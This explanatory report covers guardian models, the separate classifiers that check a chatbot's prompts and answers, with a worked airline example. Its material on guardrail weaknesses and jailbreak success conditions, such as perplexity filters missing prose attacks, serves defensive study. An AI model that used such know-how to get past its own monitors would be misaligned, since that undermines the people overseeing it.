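# Guardian models: a separate model that checks what a language model reads and writes

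## What is a guardian model?

A guardian model is a machine-learning model that checks what another model reads and writes. The model it checks, called the primary model, is the language model behind a chatbot or assistant. The primary model takes in a prompt (the user's text plus anything the software adds) and produces an answer. While the system is in use, the guardian model reads the prompt, the answer or both and compares them with a content policy, the written rules on what people may ask and what the system may say or do. It then returns a verdict, often a single word such as "unsafe" with the name of the broken rule, or a number between 0 and 1. Developers also call such a model a guard model, a guardrail model or a safety classifier, though some use "guardrail" for a wider set of controls.

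A guardian model can often be small because its job is less open-ended than the primary model's. The primary model has to compose one of thousands of acceptable answers to a question about changing a flight, while the guardian model reads an existing text and picks from a short list of labels. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, puts the typical guardian model at 2 to 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

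A guardian model needs to judge the prompt and the answer separately, because either can be harmless when the other is not. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Llama Guard*, the paper on Meta's guardian model of the same name. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant says to steal one from the zoo. The question is fine, but the answer falls under criminal planning. The developer's notes in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) include the reverse case, in which a user asks how to steal money, the assistant declines, and the guardian model labels the prompt unsafe and the answer safe.

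### An airline chatbot, and a real one

Suppose an airline runs a support chatbot that answers questions about baggage, delays and fares. The chatbot must not promise refunds outside company policy. A guardian model checks each answer for such promises before the customer sees it.

In a similar real case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. According to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot told customers who had already travelled that they could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount, but did not get it.

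The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

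A guardian model with a list of general harms would almost certainly not have stopped that answer. Llama Guard's original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A polite sentence about a refund form fits none of them, so a guardian model using that list would have been correct, by the list's standard, to let it through. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Air Canada case as an example of a business-specific error that lies far outside the fixed categories of models like Llama Guard.

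Even with the added rule "do not promise refunds outside company policy", the guardian model can recognize the chatbot's error only if it also has the airline's refund policy, either in its input or learned in training. The wording of the answer doesn't reveal the error, because many companies do accept claims within 90 days.

### Counting the mistakes

A guardian model can flag an acceptable answer or miss a violation, and several measures track these errors. Suppose the invented airline gives full refunds only to customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking or whose flight the airline cancels, and gives no partial refunds. Customers must request bereavement fares before they travel. The guardian model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with a higher score for a likelier violation. The table lists ten answers with made-up scores, and its second column gives the judgement of a careful person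 who has the rules at hand.

| The chatbot's answer | Breaks the policy? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Your flight boards at gate 14. | No | 0.02 |
| 2. I'm sorry for your loss. | No | 0.06 |
| 3. The refund rules are on our Fares page. | No | 0.21 |
| 4. I can't refund this ticket, because you booked it last month. | No | 0.35 |
| 5. You booked two hours ago, so you can cancel and get all your money back. | No | 0.74 |
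| 6. We cancelled your flight, so we will refund it. | No | 0.62 |
| 7. You missed the flight, but I'll refund you in full. | Yes | 0.97 |
| 8. Fly now and claim the bereavement fare afterwards. | Yes | 0.58 |
| 9. Your ticket is non-refundable, but I'll make an exception. | Yes | 0.91 |
| 10. Send us the form when you're back and we'll sort out the difference. | Yes | 0.41 |

The airline has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats an answer as a violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardian model flags answers 5 to 9. The flags on 7, 8 and 9 are correct. Answers 5 and 6 are false positives, which are permitted content that the model flags. It flags them because they promise money back, but the customer is entitled to that money. Answer 10, which promises a refund without using the word, is a false negative, forbidden content that the model does not flag.

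Recall is the share of violations that the guardian model catches, in this case three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: three out of five, or 60%. F1 combines the two into one figure, their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

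Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. At 0.8, the guardian model flags only answers 7 and 9. Precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 50% because both bereavement answers now reach the customer. At 0.3, it catches all four violations but also flags answers 4, 5 and 6, so precision is 57%.

F1 is 0.67 at both the 0.5 and 0.8 thresholds, even though one setting annoys customers who are owed a refund and the other lets through half of the false promises. An airline choosing a guardian model therefore needs to see precision and recall separately.

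Some developers use more than one cut-off. Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, an IBM explainer built around a travel planner, treats scores up to 0.3 as safe, sends those from 0.4 to 0.7 for review and advises flagging or restricting those from 0.8. (Answers 4 and 5 above, at 0.35 and 0.74, would fall into the gaps between her bands.)

Another common measure is the false positive rate, the share of permitted content that the guardian model flags. In the example, it is two out of six at the 0.5 threshold, which would be far too high in practice. NVIDIA ran its own model on three sets of test questions that the company assumed were entirely harmless, and estimated rates between 0.1% and 6%. Even at a low rate, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers break the rule, and the guardian model catches 8 of them while flagging 1% of the rest,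 it produces about 100 false alarms and 8 correct flags, a precision of about 7%.

### From comment moderation to guardian models

Websites were using automatic moderation services to screen what people posted before chatbots were built on language models. These services include the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, and similar ones from OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer sends text over the internet and gets back scores for categories such as hate or harassment. The classifiers behind such services traditionally learn from thousands of labelled examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, they are not trained on the policy itself that the labellers applied.

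Inan and colleagues thought these services were a poor fit for chatbots, though they were the obvious thing to reuse when companies began offering chatbots to the public. None of the services treated checking the user's messages and checking the assistant's as separate problems, although users mostly ask for help and assistants mostly give it. Each service enforced a fixed policy, and developers could not retrain it for their own purposes because they could reach it only over the internet. The services also used small models that were less capable than the newer language models.

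Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. The team started with the smallest version of Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further to label conversations as safe or unsafe. They chose this version, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs down. OpenAI's Moderation API already used a language model, since the Llama Guard paper describes it as "GPT-based", but Llama Guard was the first widely used guard in which the language model followed written instructions. Its input included the list of harms, so a developer could edit the list without retraining the model. Meta also published the model's weights, which let anyone run and alter a copy. Hoover and colleagues and Turing Post both begin their accounts of the field with Llama Guard.

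Later versions covered more hazards and more kinds of input. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code-running tools, in eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. In 2024 Meta added a version that reads images. Google's ShieldGemma, also from 2024, checks text, and its successor, ShieldGemma 2, which has 4 billion parameters, checks images.

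IBM's Granite Guardian models check for more than harmful content. Many chatbots first look up documents and pass them to the primary model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but the answer can still contradict the documents. Granite Guardian can check for this, and IBM calls the check groundedness. In an example from IBM's documentation, the retrieved text gives 16 July 1964 as the date of the first showing of Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. The answer gives 24 December 1922, the birth date of the man who showed it, and Granite Guardian flags the answer. This check is the most relevant to the Air Canada error, provided that the system had retrieved the page on bereavement travel.

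Granite Guardian also checks tool calls, the structured commands a language model writes to make other software do something, such as look up a booking or issue a refund. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video, and the primary model writes a command with a parameter name that the comment tool does not have. The guardian model flags the command because it would not work, even though it contains nothing offensive.

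The most recent change is that some guardian models are now built to enforce whatever policy the developer writes. Llama Guard could in principle take any list of categories, but it did poorly in one test on the sort of rules that companies set for their chatbots. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an extra category for "Policy Violations" and ran it on 543 test dialogues, where its F1 score was 13.1%. They built the test themselves and were presenting a rival model, DynaGuard, which accepts custom policies. They attributed part of the low score to violations that spread over several turns and to users who try to trick the chatbot, but 13.1% is still very low. Several large developers have since released models that also accept custom policies.

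### Guardian models in late 2026

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* describes a model that reads text together with several images. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a text, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. It does not accept images, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). Three newer models date from 2026. Granite Guardian 4.1 replaces version 3.3, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* suggests using it to check a customer-facing chatbot for "off-policy" answers, which is almost exactly the airline's problem. NVIDIA's model followed in June. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), from August, describes the newest model. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score.

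| Model | Described by | Parameters | What it checks | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* | 12 billion | Prompts and answers, text and images | Built-in hazard list |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Messages, answers and whole chats, text only | Developer's own policy |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM Research | 8 billion | Prompts, answers, use of retrieved documents, tool calls | Built-in or custom criteria |
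| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | Prompts and answers, with one optional image | Built-in list or custom policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Prompts, answers and images | Developer's own question |

Alibaba's Qwen team also has a guardian model, Qwen3Guard, the first in its family. According to Qwen (2025), it checks prompts and answers in English, Chinese and other languages, and reports a level of risk as well as a category.

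Guardian models can no longer be assumed to be small, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is 40 times the size of Shieldstral. Their language support also varies. NVIDIA lists 12 supported languages, while Granite Guardian 4.1 supports only English, which would matter to an airline with French-speaking customers in Montreal. *Granite Guardian 4.1*, the model's page on Ollama (a service for running models on one's own computer), advises developers to test custom criteria, such as a refund rule, before putting them into production.

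## Is a guardian model the same thing as a guardrail?

Some writers use the two terms for the same thing, while others treat a guardian model as one kind of guardrail among several. A few also use "guardrail" to include the safety training of the primary model, and politicians who call for guardrails on AI usually mean laws. Researchers tend to define the word for their own purposes without arguing that other definitions are wrong. The difference still matters to a buyer such as the airline, because a supplier who says its chatbot "has guardrails" could mean any of these.

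### Several names for one model

Hoover and colleagues open their DynaGuard paper with "Guardrail models, often called guardian models", and treat the names as interchangeable. Other papers choose one name. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) uses "guardian model" for a model that moderates people's interactions with a deployed model. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) call the model they built at the games platform Roblox a "guardrail model".

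Sources agree on what Google's ShieldGemma does, but they have given it most of the names in use for such models. Turing Post calls it a guardian model. *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 "guardrail models," uses that term for it, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) calls it both a "guard model" and a "safety classifier."

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, favours "classifier", as in its Constitutional Classifiers, and uses "safeguards" for its protections more broadly. OpenAI named a model gpt-oss-safeguard, and *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also calls its guard model a safeguard. "Safety classifier" suits a model like Llama Guard, which sorts text into hazard categories, but fits the airline's model less well, because a wrong promise about a bereavement fare is hardly a safety problem in the usual sense.

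Hoover and colleagues also use "guardrail" to mean the rule itself. Their abstract describes guardian models as "enforcing guardrails", and they describe their dataset as containing 40,000 "guardrail policies". In this sense, the airline's guardrail would be "Do not promise refunds outside company policy", and the guardian model would be the software that applies it. Context usually makes the meaning clear in a research paper, but in a company's brochure "our guardrails" could refer to a page of rules that no software enforces.

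### Guardrails as a toolkit

Turing Post describes a guardian model as "one way to implement guardrails" and guardrails as "the full toolkit of measures", though it acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. Guardrails also include rules and filters, so a list of banned words is a guardrail but not a guardian model.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful version of this usage. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. The paper covers guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a system do what its safeguards should prevent. It defines guardrails as "external defense mechanisms that monitor and control LLM [large language model] interactions".

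They also put the definition into symbols. A guardrail G assesses some content X and returns either "allow" or "block". X can be the user's prompt P, the primary model's answer R, or features from inside the primary model. After a "block", the system replaces R with a stock refusal. If the guardrail reads prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only when

Assess(G, P) = allow **and** Judge(R, goal) = true

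The second condition means that the answer contains the harmful material the attacker wanted. For a guardrail that reads answers, R replaces P in the first condition. An attacker therefore has to get past both the guardrail and whatever the primary model learned in training about refusing. Wang and colleagues use "guardrail" only for the first of these, but their definition doesn't require it to be a model.

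The survey sorts more than 40 guardrails by six properties. The two most useful for clarifying the vocabulary are the stage at which a guardrail acts and the technique it uses. This table gives examples from the survey.

| Stage | Rules | Classifiers and statistics | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the primary model gets the prompt | Text patterns that match attacks | Prompt Guard, a small classifier for attack prompts | Llama Guard, reading the prompt |
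| While the primary model works | None | Detectors that read its internal states | None |
| After it has answered | Keyword lists | Perspective API | Llama Guard, reading the prompt and answer |

Some statistical guardrails work very differently from a guardian model. One kind measures a prompt's perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and flags prompts above a threshold. This can catch attacks that add machine-made gibberish to a request, because the gibberish raises the perplexity. The filter doesn't use a list of harms or assess whether the request is acceptable, and it misses attacks written in ordinary prose.

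The other four properties are how much text the guardrail looks at, whether it alters the input while testing it, whether it needs access to the primary model's internals, and whether it can explain its decision.

NVIDIA uses different terms again in the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, its software for putting checks around a language model. *NeMo Guardrails Terminology* calls the model that answers the user the "main model" and a model that performs a particular check, such as content safety or staying on topic, a "task model". In these terms, a guardian model is a task model. A "rail (or guardrail)" is a piece of configuration that controls the exchange at a certain point. An input rail acts before the main model gets the prompt, and an output rail acts before the user gets the answer. Either can reject the text or alter it, for instance by masking personal data.

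Another edition of NVIDIA's page adds retrieval rails for documents the system has looked up, dialog rails that steer the conversation, and execution rails for actions such as tool calls. Suppose the airline sets up an input rail that masks passport numbers, an output rail that sends each answer to a guardian model, and an execution rail that stops any refund above 500 dollars. Of these three guardrails, only the output rail needs a guardian model.

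The execution rail shows that the toolkit now extends beyond text. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) describes guardrails as control layers around a model's inputs, outputs and "external actions", including limits on which files a model can open and which code it can run.

Most guardian models are guardrails, but some don't fit the category neatly. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* proposes a guardian model that gives the primary model a risk label and advice but never blocks anything. Advice doesn't fit either of Wang and colleagues' two outcomes, "allow" and "block". Turing Post also mentions guardian models that grade the quality of answers, which don't have to restrain the primary model at all.

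Guardrail models and guardrail software are also not fully separate, because a single product can contain both. NeMo Guardrails, for example, can call a guardian model as a task model. Nandwana and colleagues put NeMo Guardrails in a separate line of work from guardrail models because, as they describe it, developers write its rules by hand.

### Does safety training count?

Developers also train the primary model to refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers call this sort of training "alignment".

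*CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides guardrails into "alignment-based" and "rule-based", and counts training methods as alignment-based guardrails. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly describes training as the earliest and most widely adopted way to build "behavioral guardrails".

Yao and colleagues' grouping doesn't fit well with their own definition, which describes guardrails as intermediaries between users and models. Training changes the model and puts nothing between it and the user. Their "rule-based" label is also confusing because they apply it to Llama Guard, which Wang and colleagues class as LLM-based. Wang and colleagues keep "rule-based" for methods such as keyword lists. The label isn't baseless, since Llama Guard takes written rules as input, but a trained model decides whether a text breaks them.

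Most of the other writers don't count training as a guardrail. Liu and colleagues contrast guard models with "safety alignment on the LLM itself", because a guard model is a separate model. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues make the same distinction for guardrails in general in their 2025 survey, *Foundation Models as Guardrails*. They describe alignment as adjusting the model's parameters, and a guardrail as an external system that developers can update or replace without retraining the model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) contrasts alignment with "external modular guardrails", and *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses the phrase "external defense layers".

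"External" is a loose term, however. Nguyen and colleagues' survey also covers a method in which the primary model monitors itself by following safety instructions in its own prompt, which is hard to call external. Developers can change those instructions by editing text, as they can with a keyword list, but they can't change a refusal learned in training that way. This seems a better reason to put learned refusals in a separate category.

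### Laws, company controls and guardian agents

People use the word even more loosely in public debate, where a call for "guardrails on AI" can mean a call for legislation rather than for any particular software. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) uses the word in a sense between the political and the technical ones. Its guardrails are controls that an organisation maintains from the first concept to the running system, including tests, written reports and periodic reviews. Their aims fit laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation.

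"Guardian agent" is a newer term that the research and advisory firm Gartner has promoted. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking a flight or making a payment, rather than only producing text. In a June 2025 press release, Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support "trustworthy and secure interactions with AI". It named three uses for them: reviewers, which check AI-generated content; monitors, which track what AI systems do so that a person or another system can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions.

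That definition covers a guardian model that checks the airline's answers, which would be a reviewer, but it also covers systems that make and carry out their own plans, which a guardian model doesn't do. Gartner's market guide of February 2026 has a narrower wording, quoted by The Hacker News as "Guardian agents supervise AI agents". This would exclude a guardian model on a chatbot that only answers questions. Turing Post reports that Amr Awadallah, who founded the AI company Vectara, uses "guardian agent" to mean a component that watches a language model's output for invented claims and calls in a person when the risk is high. That is close to a guardian model with a human reviewer.

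Gartner stands to gain commercially from a market with this name. In the press release, it forecasts that guardian agents will take 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, then points readers to its conferences and its research for clients. Gartner's *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI*, a webinar announcement, calls the technology "not merely an option but a necessity".

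Vendors also benefit. Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) advertises that the guide lists the company as a representative vendor. Orchid Security, which sells products for controlling what agents can access, contributed the article in The Hacker News.

The technology was still in early use when Gartner named the category. In a May 2025 Gartner poll of 147 IT leaders, only 28% had deployed any AI agents, and the 2026 guide still described guardian agents as "mainly prototypes or pilots". This doesn't make the definition wrong, but the forecast is poor evidence that guardian agents are a distinct and established kind of product.

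### Four borderline cases

From here on, "guardian model" means only a separate model that checks the primary model's inputs, outputs or actions. "Guardrail" means any control that keeps a system within set limits while it runs, whether that control is a model, a rule or a permission.

This is close to Turing Post's usage. It provides a general word that covers keyword filters and spending limits, which we would lack if "guardrail" and "guardian model" were synonyms. By excluding training, it also separates safeguards a developer can change in an afternoon from those that require retraining the primary model.

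**A keyword filter** is a guardrail but not a guardian model, because it only matches letters and contains no model to assess what an answer promises. Suppose the airline blocks every answer containing the letters "refund". Of the ten answers in the earlier example, the filter flags 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, of which only 7 and 9 break the policy. It passes both answers about bereavement fares, 8 and 10, because neither contains those letters.

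**NVIDIA's self-check** is harder to classify. The main model does the checking, under separate instructions from the ones it uses to answer. The self-check counts here as a guardrail only, because there is no second model, though someone could reasonably say that the main model also fills the role of guardian. NVIDIA's software takes the name of the main model from each incoming request, so if the airline moves its chatbot to a new model, the checker changes too. The airline would then have to test its refund check again, even though it had not edited the rule.

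**A probe** is a small classifier that reads the primary model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Wang and colleagues include such detectors among guardrails. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* notes that the guard models in its tests read only text and had no access to activations. Developers train a probe separately, but it needs the primary model's activations to work, and they cannot simply attach it to a different model. A probe is a guardrail under the definition above, but this report still calls it a probe.

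**A refusal learned in training** is neither a guardian model nor a guardrail. It is part of the primary model's own behaviour, so removing it would mean changing that model. Yao and colleagues, though, would call the training behind it an alignment-based guardrail.

| | "Guardrail" as a synonym for guardian model | "Guardrail" as a toolkit | "Guardrail" including training | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
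| Guardian model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guardian model and guardrail |
| Keyword filter | No | Yes | Yes | Guardrail |
| Self-check by the main model | No | Yes | Yes | Guardrail |
| Probe | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Guardrail |
| Refusal learned in training | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Law on AI | No | No | No | Neither |

The table has no column for public debate, where the word is loose enough to take in every row.

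### What "has guardrails" leaves out

Suppose three suppliers each offer the airline a chatbot "with guardrails". One has a keyword filter, another has a guardian model with a fixed list of harms, and the third has only a primary model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Each supplier is using the word correctly under some usage in the research literature, so the airline can't tell from the word alone whether a separate model exists, what it reads, or who can change its rules.

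Suppose the airline extends its refund window from 24 to 48 hours. If a guardian model reads the airline's policy, staff can edit that policy. If the product uses a fixed list of harms, they have nothing to edit, because the list never included refunds. With the third product, they depend on the supplier to retrain the model or add some other control.

The definition of "guardrail" also changes the numbers a supplier can quote. Wang and colleagues use two measures of failure. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful result from the whole system. For example, if the airline's chatbot faced 100 attacks, the guardian model might pass 40 of them and the primary model might refuse 30 of those 40. The pass guardrail rate would be 40%, but the attack success rate would be only 10%. For this same system,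 a supplier could advertise that its guardrails stop 90% of attacks if it counted learned refusals as guardrails, but only 60% if it counted just the guardian model.

Promises of perfect guardrails need even more care. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls for "precision in how we talk about the technology" and supports this with a proof. The proof assumes that the language model can produce any finite string of text and that the guard can be any computer program. Under these assumptions, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy.

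A ban on the letters "refund" meets that condition, so even a simple filter can enforce it exactly, but the ten answers showed that it's the wrong rule for the airline. If a policy fails the condition, no guard can do both jobs perfectly, whether the supplier calls it a filter, a classifier or a guardian model. The proof doesn't establish how often a guard will make mistakes in practice, so testing is still needed to measure its error rates.

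## How does a guardian model reach a verdict?

Most guardian models are language models, so they write a verdict as they would any text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and with the usual settings for this job it writes the most likely one. The verdict is the next word after a long prompt, so it depends heavily on what developers put in the prompt and how they trained the model to continue it.

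### One answer from the airline's chatbot

A customer tells the airline's chatbot that her father has died and she is flying out tonight, and asks for the bereavement fare. The chatbot answers, "Fly tonight, and we should be able to look at the fare when you're back." The airline requires customers to request bereavement fares before they travel, so the answer breaks the policy, though it only hints that she can get the fare later.

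The airline's software puts the exchange into a template, a fixed text with gaps for the conversation and the rule. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the template for IBM's first models of that name. It first assigns the model the role of a safety agent and specifies whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's. The conversation follows, between markers that show where it begins and ends, and then the definition of the risk, between its own markers. The template ends with the question of whether the message is harmful according to that definition, and allows only "Yes" or "No". The airline's definition might read "The assistant offers a refund or discount that the policy below does not allow", followed by the policy.

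The current version has a different layout, described in IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*. The conversation comes first, as an ordinary chat, and the instructions follow in one block as a final user message. The block specifies whether the model should reason before it answers and includes the criterion, along with an instruction to answer "yes" if the assistant's last text meets the criterion and "no" otherwise.

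This wording is more general, but "yes" no longer always signals a problem. In one of IBM's examples, the criterion is that each line of a poem must start with a capital letter. The fourth line doesn't, so the correct output is "no", meaning the poem has failed. In another, the criterion is that a message contains personal information, and "yes" does signal a problem. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *GraniteGuardian* warns developers to phrase their own criteria as violations, because its software treats "yes" as a reason to reject the text. If the airline wrote "The answer follows our refund policy" instead, the software would block the correct answers and let the false promises through.

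### From a word to a score

The guardian model outputs "No" for the bereavement answer, meaning no violation. That is wrong, and we need the probabilities behind the word to see how close the decision was.

Developers often compare the probabilities of just two tokens, one for each verdict. Padhi and colleagues count variants as well. They look at the 20 likeliest candidates for the first token and ignore capitals and stray spaces. They add up the probabilities of all the candidates that contain "yes", and do the same for "no". (Read literally, this rule also counts "not" and "now" as votes for "no".) The bereavement answer might produce these made-up figures:

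| Candidate for the first token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.48 | No |
| "Yes" | 0.21 | Yes |
| "no" | 0.12 | No |
| "yes" | 0.07 | Yes |
| "YES" | 0.02 | Yes |
| Everything else | 0.10 | Neither |

The total is 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No". The last step is to normalise the two totals so that they add up to 1:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) ≈ 0.33

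The paper writes this step as a softmax over logarithms, which gives the same result. Normalising removes the 0.10 probability given to other tokens, which reflects uncertainty about how to begin the guardian's reply rather than about whether the chatbot broke the rule.

At a threshold of 0.3, the airline catches the answer. At 0.5, the customer reads it and flies.

The word and the score can disagree. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.20, the model would write "Yes" because it is the most likely token. But the score counts both spellings of "No", so it would be 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the text would pass. Granite Guardian takes its label from the first token and leaves the threshold to the developer, so the airline has to decide whether its software acts on the label or the score. The score is usually the better choice because the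 airline can adjust the threshold to suit its tolerance for mistakes.

A score of 0.33 measures how strongly the model favours one word over another, so it doesn't mean that a third of such answers break the policy. Finding out how well a given threshold works requires testing. On Padhi and colleagues' pooled tests for harmful content, for example, a threshold that flagged about 10% of the harmless texts caught 68% of the harmful ones. The airline would need its own labelled answers to find the equivalent figures for refund promises.

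Scores also helped in training Granite Guardian. Three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and Padhi and colleagues trained an early version on those labels. They ran that version on new examples and sent 1,000 with scores near 0.5 to the human labellers. The early model judged only 409 of about 11,000 answers unsafe, so selecting by score alone would have produced very few violations. The team therefore chose 400 examples that the model had labelled "Yes" and 600 that it had labelled "No".

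The 2024 method needs a small change for version 4.1, where the verdict is no longer the first token. The model first writes a reasoning section, which may be empty, and then "yes" or "no" between two tags. IBM's sample code extracts only the word, so a developer who wants a score has to read the probabilities where the word appears. The score is probably less informative if the model has reasoned first. One reasoning text in IBM's documentation ends with "the score is yes", after which the model is unlikely to give "no" much probability.

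### Llama Guard's fixed list

Llama Guard gets all its hazard categories in one prompt, each with a code such as S7 for privacy. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe content, the codes of the violated categories on the second. A single run therefore covers the whole list, whereas Granite Guardian's template holds one criterion at a time. (Granite Guardian does have a general "harm" criterion that covers several categories.)

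The short output makes Llama Guard fast. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3.4 tokens and 0.83 seconds per example for Llama Guard 3 on four A100s, a common data-centre chip. A category code explains little, though. "S7" indicates a privacy problem but not which sentence caused it.

The model's weak point is flexibility, because it was trained on a particular set of harms. To test it on company rules, Hoover and colleagues pasted each policy under the extra category for policy violations, along with general instructions, such as that the assistant should not follow only part of a rule. The model therefore had to treat breaking a rule such as "Use no more than three sentences" as a kind of unsafe content, alongside violent crimes and sexual content.

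The resulting F1 score of 13.1% is an average over six runs with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the exact figure is uncertain, but any plausible run would still score poorly. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 on unfamiliar policies and measured an F1 of 73.7%. A difference in the tests helps explain the gap. Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived their policies from the categories in public safety datasets and tested single user inputs, while Hoover and colleagues used business rules and conversations of several turns. Llama Guard seems to cope better with new descriptions of familiar kinds of harm than with business rules, such as a rule about refunds.

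### How Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard

DynaGuard receives a policy and a conversation in each prompt and judges whether the chatbot complied with the policy. Almost any language model can accept such a prompt, but training one to apply rules it has never seen is difficult. It requires many different policies, along with conversations that obey and break them. Hoover and colleagues generated most of this material with other language models.

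They began by building a rule bank. To vary the rules, people started from 25 topics, such as tone, discounts and returns, and a list of 204 industries, and wrote roughly 500 rules by hand. The team used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand these to 5,000, then removed ambiguous ones. Some rules would suit the airline, such as "Do not give discounts". Others require the chatbot to do something, such as offer a link to a customer survey at the end of every conversation.

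Next, they combined the rules into policies, usually of three or four rules but occasionally of more than 80. A language model reworded the rules to avoid repetition, which brought the total to 40,000 distinct policies.

Smaller models then wrote conversations between fictional customers and company chatbots. Some customers behave normally and others try to trick the chatbot. The chatbot either follows the rules or breaks them. In one example, a user who is about to backpack through Italy, France and Greece asks for advice on insurance. The rule requires the chatbot to point out at once that standard plans usually don't cover medical care outside the United States. The chatbot recommends the company's travel partners instead. Its reply contains nothing harmful, but it breaks the rule by leaving out the required warning.

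Hoover and colleagues labelled the conversations by having GPT-4o judge each one against a single rule at a time, because general-purpose models are better at that than at judging a whole policy. A conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot broke any of the rules. For a ten-rule policy, GPT-4o answered ten fairly easy questions, and the combined answer let the team train DynaGuard to judge all ten rules at once, which GPT-4o could not do reliably.

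Three people checked 743 of the training labels and agreed with 92.6% of them. The sample had a larger share of long policies and long conversations than the full set, so the error rate in the full set is probably lower than 7.4%.

### Training by example, then by reward

Hoover and colleagues trained Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 examples, half from their own data and half from four existing safety datasets. This stage adjusted the parameters to raise the probability of the correct label, given the rules and the conversation.

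A third of the examples also included written reasoning before the label, so the same model can work in two modes. The developer picks one by starting the model's output with a "thinking" tag or, for the fast mode, an "answer" tag. In the fast mode, DynaGuard can add an explanation after the label. This explanation is useful to a person reading the log, but it can't have influenced the verdict, because the model wrote the verdict first.

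The second stage was reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" here is a technical term for the model's way of choosing its output and has nothing to do with a content policy.) The model makes eight attempts at the same example, each with reasoning and a label, and an evaluator gives every attempt a reward. The training method then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of the group:

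advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

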